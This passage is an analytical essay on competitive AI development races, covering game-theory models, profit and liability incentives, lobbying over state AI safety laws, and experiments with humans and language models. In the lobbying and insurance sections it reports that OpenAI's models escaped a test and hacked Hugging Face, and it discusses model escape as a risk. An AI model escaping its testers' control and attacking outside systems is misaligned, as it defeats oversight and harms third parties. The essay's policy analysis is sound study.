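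if it builds AGI: 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20;

if a rival builds AGI: 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 100 = −60.

Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0. But a firm that is sure a rival will build it can expect −20 if it races and −60 if it stays out, so it races. A firm without rivals could get 0 by waiting, or spend longer making AGI safe. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate" and hope to win.

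This may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to keep pace. There are other plausible reasons why executives who warn about AI keep building it. They might believe their own company is more careful than its rivals, or they might simply enjoy the work.

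In the example, a worse potential disaster does not give firms a reason to stop. If the harm from doom rises from 100 to 1,000, the two values become −560 and −600, so winning is still better by 40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model of when firms deploy AGI. Because the catastrophe appears in every firm's payoff, it cancels out when a firm compares acting with waiting, and its size does not deter the firm.

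The cancellation holds, however, only if AGI will arrive, and be just as dangerous, whatever the firm does. Suppose that by withdrawing, the firm would lower the chance that anyone builds AGI from 100% to 90%. With doom at 1,000, withdrawing is now worth 0.9 × −600 = −540, which is better than the −560 it gets by winning. With doom at 100, withdrawing is worth −54, and the firm still races. The size of the catastrophe can therefore change the firm's decision if its withdrawal would affect the outcome. A small start-up can plausibly claim that its withdrawal would have no effect, but that claim is much less plausible for the industry leader.

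Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, but above the critical number of firms it makes a catastrophe more likely. One explanation is that resources change how much a firm has to lose by rushing. If AGI has positive expected value, better-funded firms can expect a good outcome soon without hurrying, so they have more to lose from a botched attempt. If AGI has negative expected value, more resources bring the bad outcome closer for everyone, so a firm has less to lose by taking risks to get there first.

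Limiting access to chips, a popular proposal, could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. A government would need to know whether the industry was above or below the critical number, which can't be learned from public statistics. Consolidation would also leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology, which could be dangerous even if the technology worked perfectly.

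Two other policies in the model depend on firms becoming more cautious when a competitor does. If a firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer path, its rivals have a reason to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because a promise that the firm can quietly drop gives rivals little reason to respond. A public project that puts safety before speed could also offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that these measures improve welfare in some environments.

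### When firms can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can watch each other and react. Both improve their technology at the same steady pace, and each decides when to stop for good. Until both have stopped, a disaster could permanently end all profits, and the chance of one depends only on how advanced the better technology is. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

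Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Each firm decides whether to continue by comparing the growth in its profits from better technology with the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology raises profits at a rate of 0.3 per period if the market always splits evenly, so both firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If better technology also takes customers from the rival, the growth rate for a firm that is level with its rival rises to 0.8. The extra growth comes only from customers the firms take from each other, but because of it they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. The chance of disaster within one period is about 26% at a hazard of 0.3 and about 55% at 0.8.

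Even so, the race has a limit, because at some point a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Armstrong's teams can't reach such an understanding because they each choose only once, at the same time.

The limit can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, even though it makes disaster certain. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the average delay must exceed 15 periods for this to happen, although continued racing would bring disaster after one period on average. With a shorter delay, rational firms will eventually stop, but disaster may come first.

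Distrust is a more serious problem. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. With the same example values and an average delay of two periods, their formulas imply that the firms race to ruin in every equilibrium if each believes the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%. Between about 9% and 17%, the firms may either stop together or race forever. Above 17%, cooperation becomes likely. If each firm puts the chance at 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

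That figure applies only if both firms are rational. If each has a 50% chance of being crazy, there is a 75% chance that at least one is, and a crazy firm will keep going until disaster strikes, whatever the other does.

Better monitoring can also make firms less likely to stop racing. If a suspicious firm can quickly learn what its rival is doing, it loses little by racing on until it has confirmed that the rival has stopped. But if both firms do this, neither stops. Even faster monitoring can solve the problem, because a firm that stops first can then expect its rival to respond quickly. Inspectors who could verify a halt within weeks might achieve less than expected if the companies did not already trust each other.

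### Races in which firms copy success

All these models assume that firms work out their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory to simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well and occasionally try something else. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some take them at first and then copy their rival's last move.

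A careless developer works *v* times as fast as a careful one and avoids the cost of precautions, but it has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Suppose that AI supremacy is close, so the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way. Two careful developers finish together and share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, *v* times sooner, but only with probability 1 − *p*. Carefulness is therefore better for the pair when

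1 > *v*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

A developer choosing a strategy must also consider rivals of the other type. A careful developer wins half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one, a total of 1/2. A careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, a total of 3/2, multiplied by *v*(1 − *p*). Carefulness spreads through the population when

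1/2 > (3/2) × *v*(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of disaster is above 78%, developers become careful without being told to. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if they were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and say it needs regulation. They consider carelessness better for the group when the risk is below 33%, so regulation would do harm.

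That last conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average the developers' payoffs, and they report that their results also hold when a disaster hurts several participants in the race. But people outside the industry do not share the prize. A 30% risk of commercial failure may be worth accepting to finish a product sooner, but that reasoning hardly applies when the product might kill people who never bought it.

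If supremacy is far away, ordinary income matters more than the final prize, and careful strategies usually take over in the simulations. Han and colleagues also find cases in which developers are too careful and a regulator should encourage risk-taking. Their results imply that whether a regulator should discourage or encourage risk-taking depends on how long the race will last, which forecasters have found hard to predict.

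In Han and colleagues' model, every developer competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same race on networks, where developers compete only with those they are connected to. When each developer had the same small number of connections, as on a grid, the results hardly changed. When a few developers had far more connections than the rest, unsafe behaviour became much less common, which suggests that a regulator might influence the whole population through a small minority. This is encouraging for the wider software industry but less relevant to the frontier labs, which are few and nearly all compete with one another.

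### Which conclusions hold up

The most robust conclusion is that competition can make firms less careful than they would be if they decided together. This holds whether firms choose once or repeatedly, and whether they calculate their best choice or imitate other firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls underinvestment in safety due to competition a familiar mechanism and tries to measure its size, separating the incentive to win the prize from the harm that firms do to others.

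Competition need not have this effect. The teams in Armstrong's model choose total safety when ability matters enough, and the developers in Han's do so when carelessness is almost certain to ruin them. Choi and colleagues find that firms can even be too slow. In their model, two firms choose whether to release a product now or test it privately first. If the products are similar, one firm's release shows the other whether its own is safe, so each may wait for its rival to take the risk. But when private testing is accurate, similar products make a race to the bottom more likely, because a firm has little to learn from its rival's release and much to lose by coming second. In some of these races, which Choi and colleagues call "FOMO-driven" (for "fear of missing out"), each firm releases early only because it expects the other to.

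The conclusion that more competitors mean more danger is fairly robust. It holds in the Bueno de Mesquita model and in two of the three versions of Armstrong's, but fails in some cases when teams know only their own strength. The claims about information are the least reliable, since a small element of luck can reverse Armstrong's result, and Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news can either help or hurt. The 2013 model alone is therefore not enough to justify recommending secrecy between labs.

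Whether growing danger would slow the race depends mainly on whether a firm thinks its own restraint would change anything. If firms think it would not, even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe may deter nobody. If they expect rivals to see their restraint and copy it, a higher hazard makes them stop sooner. Mathematics alone can't settle which expectation is right, because that depends on how the companies behave, and they may judge it differently.

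Firms may also disagree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard at every level of technology, but real companies have to guess. A firm that believes the hazard is low will keep going after its more worried rivals want to stop, and those rivals may not be able to tell it apart from a crazy type.

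## What the profit motive adds to competition

None of these race models depends on money. Two government laboratories or two charities would cut corners in the same way if each badly wanted to win. A company can also do harm for profit without any rival, as when a factory with no competitors pollutes a river. People who object to AGI development by profit-driven firms often treat these two dangers as one, but they need different remedies. If the problem is rivalry, turning every lab into a non-profit would not help much, and one company with no competitors might be fairly safe. That company could still be dangerous if the problem is profit.

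### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan tries to measure how much rivalry contributes. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ends the prospects of all three. Delay can lower the risk because safety research continues in the meantime, so Gan asks how much the risk must fall for a lab to accept one more month of delay.

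If the three labs acted as one company, waiting would cost them only the delay in their income. Gan sets that cost at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. A racing lab also loses ground to its rivals when it waits, which in Gan's calibration costs it another 2.5%. And a lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of the industry's hazard. The industry-wide benefit of a month's delay would therefore have to be three times as large to persuade it:

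3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25% a month.

Gan splits this total into three parts. Discounting, the cost of waiting for income, accounts for 0.25%. The hazard externality, which arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard, adds 0.50%. The contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5%. Removing one or both of the last two parts gives the following results.

| Situation | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
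|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts its own hazard in full | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule maximises their joint profit | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the total possible reduction in risk depends on which cause is removed first, because the contest and the hazard externality multiply each other. Removing the contest first cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total. The contest's average share is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

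Gan took the 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of contest that would make the labs spend half their computing power on capability. None of these values was estimated from the behaviour of real companies. The contest term therefore includes the effect of anything else that makes labs hurry. If managers raced because they thought the danger was tiny, their haste would still be counted as an effect of the contest. The method also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then produces the 50% share.

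For the question of profit, the most interesting result is the last row of the table. The rule that maximises joint profit is what a monopolist would choose, and it stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. Gan's monopolist is greedy but careful, because a catastrophe would destroy its profits. Gan leaves out losses to everyone else, however, and a monopolist would ignore many of those. (Gan also leaves out what customers would gain from faster progress.)

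The monopolist is also patient, but real owners may not be. If owners wanted a return of 20% a year instead of 3%, the monopolist would require each month of delay to reduce the hazard by about 1.7%, and Gan's formula would give 12.5% for the racing labs. Impatience for returns is one way profit-seeking could make AI development more dangerous, and rivalry among three labs triples the effect of that impatience.

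### Dependence on investors

A lab that loses money needs investors to pay for next year's chips. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, argues that a start-up that stops growing may lose its investors and have to close or sell itself to owners who will push harder. Its managers therefore have more reason to fear falling behind a rival than to fear a lawsuit over a catastrophe that will probably never happen.

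Managers also tend to hold their jobs for only a few years and report to investors every quarter. A precaution against a disaster that might occur once in fifty years lowers this year's profit, and any benefit will most likely come after the manager has left. This pressure varies among companies. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising business, so one bad year is less likely to threaten its survival. Non-profits have to please donors, but donors do not expect a financial return.

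### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but no more, however much damage it does. This protection is called limited liability. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a risk that has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage. (The numbers are invented.) The expected harm is

1% × $50 trillion = $500 billion.

If the disaster happens, the victims can take the whole company but nothing else from its owners. The expected liability is therefore at most

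1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

A $20 billion precaution that removed the risk would be a bargain for the world but would leave the shareholders $10 billion worse off.

Limited liability protects non-profits too. A non-profit lab with $10 billion in assets would have an expected liability of at most $100 million for the same risk. But a company's owners keep the gains. If taking the risk earned the company an extra $15 billion, its shareholders would gain a net $5 billion. A non-profit has no owners to receive that money, though its managers may still want it to grow.

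Some shareholders have more to lose than their stake in an AI lab. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company has a financial reason to want the lab to take precautions, because its other shares would collapse in a $50 trillion disaster. A founder with nearly all their wealth in the lab has much less financial reason to want them.

Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could not pay for the damage it might cause. There is good evidence that being judgment-proof affects a firm's behaviour. In 2001, Texas began to require oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small drillers then produced less and had substantially better environmental outcomes. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better records.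 But insurers could use a driller's history to set a price, and pricing insurance for an AI catastrophe would be much harder because one has never happened.

Trout asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most he thinks one firm could insure commercially. He thought Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while several start-ups probably could not. He concluded that the industry's main problem was not that firms are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. For accidents of this size, that conclusion looks stronger now, because Anthropic, one of his uncertain cases with a valuation of about $60 billion, has since raised about twice that in new capital. But no lab could pay for damage in the tens of trillions of dollars.

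### Lobbying over liability and audits

Companies can also try to change the rules. In April 2026, OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify for the limit, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

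Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Fortune (2026) that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter under the law when an activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. In the $1 trillion example, such a law could cut the expected liability from $10 billion to almost nothing if the company had merely been careless.

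California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, lost its requirement for third-party audits in late amendments, after technology companies lobbied against the bill. The San Francisco Public Press reports that people who worked to weaken the bill then set up a political fund with more than $100 million and shifted their efforts to New York.

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter proposal, under which independent evaluators would assess leading labs' models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. OpenAI preferred the annual audit in a new Illinois law, which mainly checks whether a lab follows its own safety rules and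 makes the required disclosures.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The Massachusetts reviews would be more work, but an annual inspection could easily come after a model's replacement was already on sale. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

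OpenAI has supported some audit requirements. It endorsed the one in Illinois, which pleasantly surprised one of its critics (Politico, *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). In August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The request followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, OpenAI backed a federal audit requirement for the first time (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

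In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores wrote that technology companies had long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's conduct in Massachusetts. The pattern is also consistent with a company that accepts audits it can plan around and resists those that might delay a release.

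Profit-seeking companies do not all take the same position on regulation. Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", putting it at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic's leaders may believe in the bill, or they may expect it to cost their rivals more. In early December, the bill was still stuck in negotiations between the two chambers. Mendelsohn (2026) writes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that it will lapse if they do not agree by 5 January.

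### When safety pays

Profit also gives companies reasons to be careful, and the strength of those reasons depends on who gets hurt and how often. Trout sorts accidents by these two factors, as in the following examples.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user follows a chatbot's bad advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted text |
| **Rare and very costly** | A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a major platform | A model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes |

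Companies have the strongest commercial reason to prevent small, frequent harm to customers. Banks hesitate to use chatbots for important work because chatbots make things up, so a lab that solved this problem would win a lot of business. People who aren't customers have no subscription to cancel, but they can sue, and Trout thinks existing insurance probably covers most claims of this size. An insurer that keeps paying claims can raise the lab's premiums, which gives the lab another reason to fix the fault.

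These incentives are much weaker for rare catastrophes, because customers seldom notice the precautions against them. A careless lab with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Insurers would not do much to discipline labs either, because their standard policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and cap the payment for any one claim.

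Trout finds some support for this in a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% of whom wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, fewer respondents said it should get "much more" priority. This suggests that they thought extreme risks were the most neglected, though the survey measured their opinions rather than company spending.

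Trout would require labs to insure against catastrophes. For example, a hypothetical lab with a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion in damage would pay a premium of at least $200 million a year. If a $50 million precaution halved the risk, the premium could fall by $100 million, and the lab would profit from the precaution that same year. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution halves the risk. Otherwise, insurance could make the lab more careless, since someone else would pay for the damage.

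Insurers also could not cover the largest losses. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, and a $50 trillion disaster would cost about 45 times that amount. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against human extinction, but he hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make the largest ones less likely. That is plausible for better security around models, but less so for precautions against the failures of a system much more capable than any that insurers have seen.

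Reputation is another incentive, but companies in the same industry partly share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer now uses those inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But the operators acted only after a serious accident, and the institute was backed by a federal regulator that could revoke their licences.

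OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face was a mild version of the escape in the table. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier development afterwards, so an accident that harms outsiders can make a lab more cautious. But the caution came after the accident, as it did at Three Mile Island, and that is too late if the disaster is irreversible.

### Evidence from nuclear power

American nuclear plants provide one of the better tests of whether a stronger profit motive harms safety. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. Before the sales, state regulators set the utilities' prices, and the utilities could pass some of their costs on to customers. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

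Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of safety changes common to all reactors. The comparison could still be biased if owners had sold the safest plants first, but Hausman found no significant difference between the two groups' earlier safety records.

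After the sales, unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction fell by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by the regulator by 35%, relative to the unsold reactors. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but Hausman could rule out even moderate increases. Average radiation exposure per worker fell by 18%. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman's explanation is that a nuclear plant earns a great deal whenever it runs, so a competitive owner has a strong reason to prevent accidents that would shut it down.

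In a summary, Hausman (2014) notes several limits of the study. Nobody can observe the probability of a meltdown directly, so the study relies on smaller events that presumably correlate with it. The explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. Even then, an owner who already plans to close a plant might skip repairs. Hausman adds that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

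The utilities that kept their reactors also had investors, so Hausman compared two ways of making a profit rather than profit-seeking with its absence. Electricity companies also were not racing each other, because one company's power is the same as another's and no owner could capture the market by running its reactor a month before a rival. The study therefore suggests that profit need not harm safety where there is a strong regulator and no first-mover advantage. AI labs currently face weak regulation and stand to gain from being first.

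### Whether AI leaders want profit or power

Some people think that profit does not drive the race. Trout observes that the heads of the leading labs talk about AGI as if whoever builds it will decide humanity's future. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is a guess about two people, but OpenAI's origins support it. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Musk helped found it partly because he did not trust Google's leaders with AGI.

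Gan's model gives the same result whether the prize is money or power, as long as the labs want it equally badly and it goes to whoever is ahead. If leaders mainly want to come first, abolishing shareholders would remove little of the competitive pressure.

In the comments on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a forum essay that disputes the inevitability of AGI, one participant argued that most technology executives are ordinary businesspeople who want market share. On this view, they already have good reason to avoid a catastrophe, since it would kill them too. They move fast because they think the danger is small or the benefits are large, not because they are forced to.

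Another participant replied that a leader weighs only the risk their own lab adds. Someone who believes rivals have already created a 20% chance of disaster might accept raising it to 21% in exchange for a much better chance of winning. If every leader reasons this way, the total risk keeps rising.

The sceptic argued that labs that felt trapped would lobby for slower progress everywhere, and knew of none that did. By September 2026, that had begun to change. Axios reported that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is some evidence for the trap, at least as these leaders see it. It is weakened by OpenAI's resistance to the Massachusetts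 evaluations at about the same time, because a public appeal constrains a company much less than a binding rule does.

Even if leaders care only about power, the prospect of profit lets them move faster because it attracts the investors who pay for chips. Without it, an equally ambitious founder would have a far smaller budget. A government could make up the difference, but it might well do so to beat another country.

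## How people and firms behave under competitive pressure

The race models predict what competitors would do if they responded to payoffs in a particular way. Researchers can test whether people respond that way by having volunteers play a simple game in which the researchers know every payoff. They can also study the companies themselves, which face real stakes, but they can't rerun events without the rivals to see how competition affected them.

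### A race game with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development, then saw each other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

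Unsafe development also paid more in each round. An unsafe player earned 2.4 points if the rival was safe and 2 if the rival was unsafe. A safe player earned 1 point and 0.6 points, respectively. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, which the players split if they were level. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything, with probability

*q* = *m* × (unsafe rounds / all rounds),

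where *m* was the maximum risk for that group of players: 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who finished behind faced no setback.

For players who make the same choice in every round, these rules give the following expected totals.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival | Always safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
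| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher risks, the choice between constant safety and constant haste resembles the assurance game described earlier, since the best reply to either is to do the same. But players can also mix the two. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that round carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the strategy is worth about 99 points. A player therefore gains a lot by cutting a few corners, unless the rival responds.

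Players were unsafe almost equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that players would be safer at 90%. This may be because the value of a single unsafe round was high in both groups. The researchers also measured people's attitudes to risk by offering them a choice of gambles. Those who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe, although the researchers had predicted that attitudes to risk would affect how people played.

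The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members seem to have played unsafe somewhat more often, so people did not ignore the risk altogether. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.)

### Responding to a rival's last move

In analyses they had not planned, the researchers looked for what predicted an unsafe choice across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The best predictor was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round, which multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 (a log-odds coefficient of about 0.61). A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of playing unsafe would have a chance of about 65% after seeing the rival do it.

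Falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, had a weaker effect. When both players had just been safe, each step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. But among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

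The effect of the rival's last move is also uncertain. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and just missed significance. This analysis allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, which leaves less variation to attribute to the rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so they do not claim to have measured cause and effect. A better test would pair people with a computer that played unsafe in randomly chosen rounds.

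Players in this experiment were also more likely to switch to safe development after their rival had been safe. If they were copying their rivals, this gives some support to the hope that other firms could follow one firm's visible restraint. However, the two volunteers could see each other's every move, whereas AI companies know much less about what their rivals are doing.

### What a private risk leaves out

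In most of the race models, a disaster harms every firm, but in this experiment a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. The results therefore can't show whether people hold back when their haste would hurt someone else, or whether they race, like the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, because a rival would probably cause the same disaster anyway. Someone willing to risk their own winnings might refuse to risk a stranger's, but might see no point in refusing if the stranger was about to risk both players' winnings.

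Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Unsafe development paid more in every round whatever the rival did, so some people would presumably have chosen it even without a rival. Measuring the effect of competition would require another group that faced the same risks alone.

Volunteers with two minutes for each decision are also a poor substitute for a company with a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect. The experiment is at most evidence that people in a race tend to match the risks they see a competitor take.

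### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same game, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the human players had been unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

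Most of the models also played in less varied ways than the people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and the humans showed all of them. Nearly all of the two Claude models' races fell into just two patterns, both starting with a safe move by each side. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, with 52% of its races fitting none of the eleven, a larger share than for the humans or any other model. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than the humans did. It was unsafe in almost every decision when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high.

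Models were very sensitive to how the researchers described them. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested for this. For humans, attitude to risk made almost no difference. The two results are not directly comparable because the humans had answered a question about themselves before playing, whereas the models were in effect given an instruction.

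These results do not show that some models care more about safety than others, because a model may choose "safe" without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this understanding in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but the study did not run the same test on them.

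Still, the range from 17% to 83% is a warning for the theory, because the payoffs were identical throughout and so were not enough to predict the behaviour. Researchers who use language models in place of human participants could reach very different conclusions about racing depending on which model they choose. In Pham and colleagues' races with three, four and five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs, so this is only weak evidence against the claim that crowded races are more dangerous.

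### Shorter safety tests

When a company cuts a precaution, competition may be the reason, but the company might have cut it even without rivals. Outsiders rarely have enough information to be sure which is true.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it spent testing new models for safety. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for a later model, o3. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

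The Decoder adds that, according to sources, OpenAI shortened testing so it could release models faster and keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This is fairly direct evidence that competition was the cause, since it comes from people close to the work. But the sources were anonymous, and people who test a product may not know all the reasons for its release date. Testing may also have been shortened for more innocent reasons. Companies now release models more often, so each may differ less from the one before, and software can do some of the checks that people once did by hand.

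Without rivals, OpenAI would still have lost some income by waiting, but probably not much. In Li Gan's model, a month's delay costs a racing lab about eleven times as much as it would cost a company with no competitors. The exact ratio depends on Gan's assumptions, but a company alone in its market would have little apparent reason to give testers days instead of months. Competition is therefore the most plausible main cause of the shorter tests. Whether they made anyone less safe depends on what longer tests would have found.

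### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are rules on the safeguards a model needs before further training or release. In the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

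The reasoning behind this clause is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives anyone who asks the instructions for a weapon, a second company achieves less by refusing to provide them. But if the danger is that a model might escape its developer's control, a second careless company makes an escape more likely. The clause shows that OpenAI expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI weakened them as a result.

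Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risk acceptable. That commitment was part of its original Responsible Scaling Policy, which also set safeguards for each level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

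Anthropic's safety recommendations for the industry can go much further than its own commitments. For a model that could replace its entire research staff, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even a group backed by a leading state could steal the model or use it to cause a catastrophe. Its own commitments for such a model include ambitious security research, better records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

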